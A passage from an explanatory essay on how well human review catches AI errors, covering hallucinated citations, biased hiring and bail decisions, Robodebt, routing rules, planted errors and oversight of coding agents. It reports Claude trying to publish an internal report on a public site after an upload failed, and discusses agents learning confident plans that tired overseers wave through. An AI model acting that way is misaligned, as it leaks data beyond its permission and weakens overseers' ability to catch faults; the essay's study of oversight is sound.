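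EY withdrew the report in May 2026. *The human in the loop* (Hobson, 2026) quotes EY's statement that it "takes the accuracy of all the content we publish seriously". EY said it was reviewing why it had published the report, according to Consulting.ca (*EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*).

The three credited employees were the obvious people to check the report. One of them could probably have opened the 27 links, and searched for the title whenever a link failed, in an hour or two. A dead link doesn't prove that a source is invented, because websites move and delete pages. Reading the report carefully would have been enough to spot the contradiction over the $200 billion.

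Other large firms have had similar problems. Deloitte gave a refund for a report it wrote for the Australian government, according to Fortune's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025). Fortune (2025) also described made-up academic papers in a 526-page Deloitte report on health care for a Canadian province. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) reports that GPTZero found only five of 45 citations in a KPMG report were accurate.

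These cases are evidence that a signature doesn't prove anyone checked. They provide little evidence of how many AI errors a careful reviewer would catch, because the easiest available check either didn't happen or, in Schwartz's case, didn't change his mind.

### Why known failures don't give a failure rate

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.

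In most of the American cases (885), the people responsible were representing themselves, so these aren't failures of professional review. But 587 cases involved lawyers, and the yearly number has risen quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

This rise doesn't show that lawyers are getting worse at checking. Charlotin notes that the database doesn't track the wider universe of fake citations, and lawyers who remove a fake citation before filing never appear in it. The number of known failures depends on four things:

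known failures = AI-assisted filings × share with an AI error × share of those errors the lawyer misses × share of missed errors that someone later exposes

The number of known AI-invented citations in court filings can't alone show whether lawyers check them well or badly. Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI, and the AI invents a citation in 10% of them. If lawyers catch 96% of these errors and courts or opponents expose 90% of the rest, there will be 360 known failures and 40 hidden ones. If lawyers catch only 28% and others expose 5% of the rest, there will still be 360 known failures, but 6,840 hidden ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes a similar point about institutions in general, which observe and respond only to the errors they detect.

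Estimating how many errors remain after review requires examining documents that nobody has complained about. Naito cites one such estimate, that about one in 20 papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. This doesn't measure how often reviewers catch false references, because it leaves out the papers that reviewers rejected or corrected because of them.

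### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

A citation is easy to check because the source either exists or doesn't. But someone using AI to choose between two job applicants can't look up the right answer, and may share the AI's prejudices or have different ones.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent an AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to represent work. To represent borrowing, they received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return.

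The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

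Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men instead. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair model didn't reduce bias by nationality.

This happened even though the professionals often ignored the AI. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, far less often than people followed the severely biased AI in the University of Washington hiring study. But the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, so their overrides weren't aimed at the discrimination. Such overrides reduce an AI's bias without removing it. The professionals' choices were probably less unfair to women than the generic model's own choices would have been, but they were more unfair than the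 choices professionals made without AI.

The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about equally in all three groups. A fair AI therefore made little difference to how much people favoured the kind of applicant they liked.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals described their role as representing their employer. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The 13 volunteers can't represent the whole group, but their answers are consistent with how it behaved. An overseer who sees the job as serving the company may not treat discrimination as an error to correct, particularly if nobody has asked them to. EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding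 the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

The stakes were small, with average earnings of around five euros, and the professionals knew only a few facts about each applicant. They thought that in real life they could judge a person's particular situation better than an AI could. A study of American bail judges tested a similar belief on real decisions.

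### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a city where the law required judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

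The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

Keeping the share of people released the same matters because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if they judge risk well. Otherwise, lenience would look like a lack of skill.

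A harder problem is that researchers can observe misconduct only among people whom a judge released. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court, so a wrong decision to detain goes undetected. Lenders likewise never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Angelova and colleagues solved this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within a given shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. An invented example shows how this helps:

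1. A judge releases 80% of all defendants, and 20% of those released commit misconduct. The researchers compare this judge with an algorithm that releases the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores.
2. Other judges jailed some people in that low-risk group, so its full misconduct rate is unknown. But judges who released 85% of the group saw misconduct in 15% of those released, and judges who released 95% saw it in 17%.
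3. Extending this line to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives 18%, which is the estimate for the algorithm. The judge's 20% is two points worse.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many risk scores and corrected for chance differences between judges. The method greatly affects the result. If they had assumed only that anywhere from none to all of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

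The result still depends on the line continuing as expected, although other ways of extending it gave similar answers. It also assumes that judges were trying to do what the law required. A judge with another goal, such as keeping families together, could wrongly appear unskilled. But the findings were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They used the facts available to the algorithm much as their colleagues did. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographics such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an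 out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on behaviour suggestive. Their data also can't reliably identify which judges are good, so a court couldn't let only the best 10% overrule the algorithm. Public pressure doesn't seem to help much either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct barely changed.

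### What happened when Australia removed the human check

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best evidence for human oversight. It used simple arithmetic, not modern AI, but it shows what can happen when a government stops having people investigate each case.

The welfare department had long compared benefit recipients' reported incomes with their tax records. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 mismatches a year, picking the files where overpayment seemed most likely, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). The department began automating this work with pilots in 2015 and opened an online platform in September 2016. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

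Information Age explains that the system calculated someone's fortnightly earnings by dividing their yearly income by 26. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. The system would count $500 as her earnings for every fortnight on benefits, although she had correctly reported earning nothing, and would bill her for money she didn't owe.

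The government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

An officer who asked the woman in the example for her payslips would have seen when she earned the money and would have dropped the case. Human investigation could have prevented many false debts because officers could obtain evidence that the computer lacked. The bail judges had much less chance to obtain further evidence, since they generally made their decisions before the hearing, using the same report that contained the algorithm's scores.

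The expansion probably also made false debts more common. In passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Commission noted that a mismatch didn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the 20,000 files reviewed each year probably already included most of the overpayments. The additional files would then have contained fewer real debts and needed more careful checking, but they were checked less carefully.

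But the scheme also rested on an unlawful rule that averaged income alone could prove a debt, and a person checking individual notices might not have stopped it. Even when someone had earned the same amount every fortnight, so that averaging gave the right figure, the department needed other evidence before it could demand the money. An officer instructed to accept the average as proof could have checked every calculation, found no mistake and approved an unlawful notice.

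Catching that fault required someone to examine the rule itself and have the power to change it. Information Age describes this way of raising debts as known to be illegal, yet 526,000 people received debt notices. The scheme ran until November 2019. That year, one recipient, a Ms Masterton, went to the Federal Court to have her debt wiped.

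## Which ways of organising review catch more errors

When an AI produces more than an organisation's staff can check, the organisation has to choose which cases they review, as Australia's compliance officers did before Robodebt. It also has to decide what reviewers see next to each output and whether they find out if they were right.

### Deciding which cases a person sees

Research on "learning to defer" studies how an AI system can learn when to hand a case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all errors count equally, this routing rule produces the fewest:

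send the case to the person if P(person is right | features of the case) ≥ P(AI is right | features of the case)

The features are whatever the system knows about the case, such as the subject of a letter. An AI that is better on average can still be the wrong choice for some cases. If people's time is expensive, the organisation can factor in its cost, so that a case goes to a person only when the person is better by a wide enough margin.

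Suppose the letter office receives 1,000 letters of three kinds. It either sends the AI's reply unchecked or has a clerk write one without AI. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of letter | Letters | AI right | Clerk right | AI's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 700 | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Complaint about one school | 200 | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Question about a rule that has just changed | 100 | 50% | 85% | 97% |

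The AI alone would get 124 letters wrong, and clerks alone 70. Under the rule, the AI answers the routine questions and clerks write only the remaining 300 letters, which reduces the errors to 49.

The office may not know how accurate the AI is on each kind of letter, and may use the AI's stated confidence score instead. This works if the score is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. Here the score is far too high on letters about the rule that has just changed, perhaps because the briefing pack is out of date and nothing in it looks doubtful. Routing by this score leaves those 100 letters with the AI and raises the total to 84 errors, more than if clerks had written every letter.

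Mozannar and Sontag train the AI with "defer" as one more possible answer, which avoids comparing two separate confidence scores. They use past cases for which they have both the right answer and the expert's, so the AI can learn to leave the cases the expert handles best to the expert and concentrate on the others. This is especially useful for a simple model that can't do well on everything. But the method needs records of what people decide without AI, and an organisation stops collecting those once every reviewer sees the AI's answer first.

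*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows that when a score determines which labels people review, the share sent for review can vary widely between set-ups with similar accuracy. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. The eight set-ups differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning, but their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent any label with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the labels, depending on the set-up.

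This matters because a reviewer can't catch an error in an output they never see:

overall catch rate = share of AI errors that reach a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer catches

With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of labels. Unflagged labels were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all labels, which implies that about 65% of the errors would have reached a reviewer. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors they saw would have caught about 39% of all errors. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% of labels, and accuracy among the rest was almost the same as overall, so even a perfect reviewer of the flagged labels would have left about 31% of all labels wrong.

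Yorke cautions that when the model reasons first, the score may be taken from the text before its final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an office could make the same mistake without noticing, because the AI's overall accuracy would look normal.

An office could instead run several set-ups and review only the cases where they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, this would have sent 24.3% of the questions to reviewers. But on 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. If the coders were right, those 191 make up more than half of the default set-up's errors.

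### Telling reviewers where to look

A routing rule can select a case without showing the reviewer what is wrong with it. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated the effect of giving more specific guidance to reviewers in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, so many want staff to check cases before paying benefits.

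The simulation compares three ways of directing those checks. A risk score ranks households by how likely their payment is to be wrong, but the reviewer still has to find the error. An AI flag points to a particular discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip, but the AI can't flag income that the applicant never mentioned. In the combined approach, reviewers check all the flags first and then search the riskiest unflagged households.

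Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that start at or above 6%, the combined approach brings 26 below that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where the first two both succeed, using risk scores alone typically takes about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined approach.

These results depend on assumed rates. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the documents and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so reviewers correct only 64% of detectable errors this way. Checking a flag takes five minutes, while an ordinary search of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Under these assumptions, it is unsurprising that flags save money. The next table shows how the results change if reviewers correct more or fewer of the real errors the AI flags.

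| Share of real flags that reviewers correct | Jurisdictions below 6% with AI flags alone | Jurisdictions below 6% with the combined approach |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

If the AI flags only 60% of detectable errors instead, the combined approach still succeeds in 25 jurisdictions. Poor reviewing does slightly more damage than poor flagging because reviewers search the households without flags but check only the flag in households that have one. In a variant where reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged households' cases, all 27 jurisdictions get below 6%, usually at a higher cost. A clerk whose screen highlights one doubtful sentence might also neglect the rest of the letter, but the simulation assumes this behaviour, so it can't show how common it is.

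### Warnings and explanations

Reviewers may also catch more errors if they see how reliable each answer is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

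The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the cues helped, but the benefit could be anything from slight to large. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those would be about 15 points. The trial can't show which cue was responsible, because the same physicians saw both. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, since a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which recommendation to doubt.

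The rating is an automatic second check, and it can fail as any second reviewer can. Other models may spot errors planted by a researcher more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which they might also make. If all three models miss an error, the physician sees a green light beside it and may look less carefully than they would without a rating.

A written explanation gives the reviewer reasons instead of a rating. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 people without medical training. Participants judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

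| Change in lay people's accuracy | Prediction alone | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Over all 12 photographs | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, adding an explanation raises overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, even though it makes people worse at catching the AI's errors. An organisation that compared only total scores would pick the written explanations, which would be the wrong choice if it wanted people to catch the AI's mistakes.

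Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease themselves. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation they saw. This may be partly because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. But medical students followed the AI more on the same task, which suggests that expertise offered some protection. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, with the same main figures. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

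The written explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy better (correlation 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This would be useful where reviewers pass doubtful cases to someone more senior.

Specialists may benefit more from an AI's explanation than non-specialists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. They worked without AI or with one of three kinds of output: a single diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital, reports that those who saw the step-by-step explanation were the most accurate, and says it helped them compare the AI's recommendation with their own knowledge. A radiologist can check the scan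 for features the explanation mentions, while someone who doesn't know what an irregular border looks like can judge only whether the explanation sounds convincing.

### Letting reviewers find out whether they were right

Reviewers might learn when to believe an AI if someone told them how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. The typical one was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 98 of the 370 comparisons involved such feedback.

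Explanations without feedback went with negative synergy, meaning that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback, the estimate was positive but uncertain:

| | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

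Feedback made no clear difference in experiments where the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn whether an AI that gives explanations is reliable. A reviewer who sees both explanations and feedback might notice, for example, that the AI tends to be wrong when it relies on a particular feature.

This evidence is correlational. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have used tasks better suited to people working with AI. Berger and colleagues also examined three experiments with data on each answer. When participants had useful signals to learn from, they came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, which raises accuracy but isn't the same as learning to catch the AI's errors.

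Feedback is also harder to provide at work. A clerk may hear about a wrong letter only if the recipient complains, and a radiologist may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer. When errors are rare, most feedback will confirm that the AI was right. Caruso and colleagues found that people missed more rare targets when they got feedback after every case, so constant feedback on a very accurate AI could make reviewers less vigilant. They might learn more from discussing a set of cases chosen to include many AI errors, though Berger and colleagues' data can't be used to test this.

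### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer

Experiments give only partial support to the idea that reviewers should commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare its assessment with the physician's and criticise each diagnosis.

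Physicians averaged 75% before seeing any AI output and 82% after seeing it and revising their answers. Those who saw the AI's assessment first averaged 85%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6 points), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so its influence usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial is weak evidence about which order helps people catch errors.

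Xu and colleagues also tested both orders and found no difference in final accuracy. But seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. They counted participants as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so this measure is crude. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the researchers suggest having users give a diagnosis first and then use the AI to propose other possibilities.

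Everett and colleagues found, however, that the AI can anchor on the person's answer when the person answers first. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's answer. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the reviewer's judgement without showing it to the AI.

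A record of first judgements is useful even if it doesn't improve the decisions. It shows how often the AI led reviewers to change a right answer to a wrong one, and it provides data on unaided accuracy for setting a routing rule. The extra time required depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at the scan anyway, but a clerk who wrote a full reply before opening the draft would lose the half hour that the tool is supposed to save. The clerk could instead note the deadline or rule that the reply should contain, which takes less time but protects only against errors in those details.

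### Separate tasks and easier corrections

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who study medical AI, argue that radiologists and AI should mostly stop working on the same task. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements they proposed in 2025. In one, the AI prepares the patient's history and the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, some cases go to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. Rajpurkar and Topol expect dividing the work to avoid both automation bias and automation neglect, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

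Rajpurkar and Topol say that hospitals still need to test this proposal in pilots. The third arrangement has the most support, because it resembles both the triage in the MASAI mammography trial and the division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for chest X-rays. The other two avoid having a person and an AI disagree about the same scan, but they create a new way for errors to go unnoticed. If the AI leaves an important illness out of the patient's history, the radiologist may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Someone still has to check the AI's work, or at least a sample of it.

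Making corrections easier takes fewer resources, but the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that it would make reviewers readier to object without making them better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is still worthwhile where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, especially if someone checks the objection before changing the output. In the food assistance checks that Chohlas-Wood describes, a reviewer who finds an error sends the case back to the original caseworker, so the reviewer doesn't have to fix it.

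### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Most of these designs depend on the share of real errors that reviewers correct, which organisations rarely know. Chohlas-Wood had to assume that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them, and a state that adopted the system would need to find out whether its own reviewers do. One way is to plant known errors in their normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and count how many they catch.

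If 2% of the AI's drafts are wrong, adding eight letters with planted errors to the letter office's 800 each month would raise the share of letters with errors to about 3%. That probably isn't enough to make clerks much more alert. After a year the office would have 96 planted errors, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The office would also need a reliable way to stop planted letters from reaching the public, even when a clerk has approved them.

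The result applies only to the kinds of error that the office plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught typing errors far more often than errors that required knowing the reporting rules, so an office that planted only typing errors would overestimate how many errors its clerks catch. If the office planted four kinds equally, it would plant 24 of each in a year, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for each kind. It could plant more, at the risk of making clerks unusually watchful, or concentrate on the kinds that do the most harm.

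Planted errors also can't measure how often reviewers introduce errors into correct outputs. To measure that, the office has to check a sample of the changes clerks make to ordinary letters. Clerks who know about the test may start to object to anything slightly odd, which would raise the measured catch rate while adding errors elsewhere.

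## Overseeing AI agents, and checks that need no human reader

A clerk can read all of a drafted letter before it goes out. An AI agent is harder to check because it acts as it goes along. The letter office might replace its drafting tool with an agent that reads the incoming email, searches the department's files, updates the sender's record, closes duplicate cases and sends the reply. The clerk would then have to approve a series of actions, often one at a time, while the agent waited.

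Each approval request shows the clerk only a small part of the job. Whether the agent should close a case may depend on something it read ten steps earlier that the clerk hasn't seen. The clerk is also under time pressure, because the person who approves an agent's actions is usually the one who wants the task finished. Spotting a mistake in the final letter also doesn't restore a record the agent has already deleted.

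Small fault rates add up over a long task. If each of n steps has an independent probability p of going wrong, then:

chance of at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI agent takes 50 steps and each has a 1% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 39%. The fault rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per step to bring this below 5%. If a reviewer checks every step and catches 60% of the faults, the chance that at least one gets through is still 18%. A reviewer who also objects to 3% of correct steps would wrongly interrupt a typical run once or twice.

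Real faults often aren't independent, since an agent that misreads the first email may get every later step wrong. For a given average fault rate, this concentrates the faults in fewer runs. Agents also repair some of their own mistakes, and many faults do no harm.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would replace most of these requests. It reports that users approve 97% of the requests. Most commands are probably safe, so a better measure of oversight is how often people catch a dangerous one.

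To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check, an AI classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

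| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, but they would have caught about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. As with other pairs of reviewers, the two seem prone to missing some of the same commands.

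The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers whose own database was at risk might check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and its announcement doesn't give the automatic check's false-alarm rate in the experiment. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

Data from real use also favor the automatic check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. People who chose manual approval may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

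### How developers oversee agents in practice

Developers do more than approve an agent's requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used software agents at work. They set limits and wrote instructions before a task, planned the work with the agent, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the code afterwards.

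They rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Instead, they split large jobs into small pieces so that each result would be easier to check. Some spent a lot of time on plans because a design is easier to fix than finished code. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, but people seem to engage more when they can see the whole task.

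Many developers relied on substitutes for reading the finished code. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed its tests, or that a quick look would reveal any problem. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another insisted on understanding every line, because colleagues would need to rely on that knowledge when deciding how to connect their own systems.

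Reviewing also became more tedious when the agent made a mistake. After each correction, developers felt they had to reread the code, because the agent might have changed something unrelated.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the study may understate how difficult oversight becomes when an agent works alone for hours. The study also relies on what developers said they did, so it can't show how many errors they missed because of their shortcuts.

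### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that human oversight of agents gets worse with use. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can follow, so people start approving them out of habit. Because people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill and awareness to notice when something is wrong.

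Mitchell and colleagues add that user fatigue could make the agents worse. Tired users may approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and an agent trained on those approvals may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence that fatigue weakens human oversight is fairly good. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they already missed most dangerous commands before fatigue had much time to develop, so breaks and shorter shifts would probably not fix the problem.

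The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results, and the finding that people had weaker brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model doesn't show that they would miss an agent's mistakes. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a potential risk. To test the central claim, researchers would need to plant faults in the same developers' work before and after months of using agents, and include a comparison group that regularly worked without them.

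Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. Anthropic's data suggest that many people adapt by removing some or all of the requests for authorisation. About 62% of users had switched off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

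Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better explanations and records would solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but point out that a tired person has to read them too. They propose combining them with measures that work even when the overseer's judgement is poor, such as rotating staff, planting errors and leaving approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it.

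### Limits on access, spending and irreversible actions

An organisation can also limit the damage from a missed fault by restricting what an agent can do. A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps an agent's tools away from everything else on a computer. An agent without access to customer records can't leak them, even if its user is inattentive. These restrictions need maintenance because, according to Anthropic, someone has to configure each new capability.

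Spending limits work in much the same way. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a test in which agents get $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training AI models. An agent may waste its whole budget, but it can't spend more than that.

Reversibility matters most for actions an agent has to take to do its job. A backup can restore a deleted file, and a one-hour delay on outgoing letters would let a clerk recall one. But neither can take back private information after someone has read it, so preventing leaks depends more on limiting access. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic check stopped it.

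Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories of action that the check should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. They are a weaker safeguard than a sandbox without internet access, because the AI still has to classify each action correctly.

These limits take care to set up, and some people set them badly. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules letting it run certain commands without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. It is safer to refuse by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code runs unattended in its default mode, it rejects any action that would need approval unless someone has allowed it in advance.

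Limits on what an agent can do also can't make its work correct. An agent that can write letters but not send them may still make a mistake in one, and a person or an automated check has to find it.

### A proof that nobody has to read

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do all of that checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

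Nobody had to, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every logical step, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later, after establishing four things:

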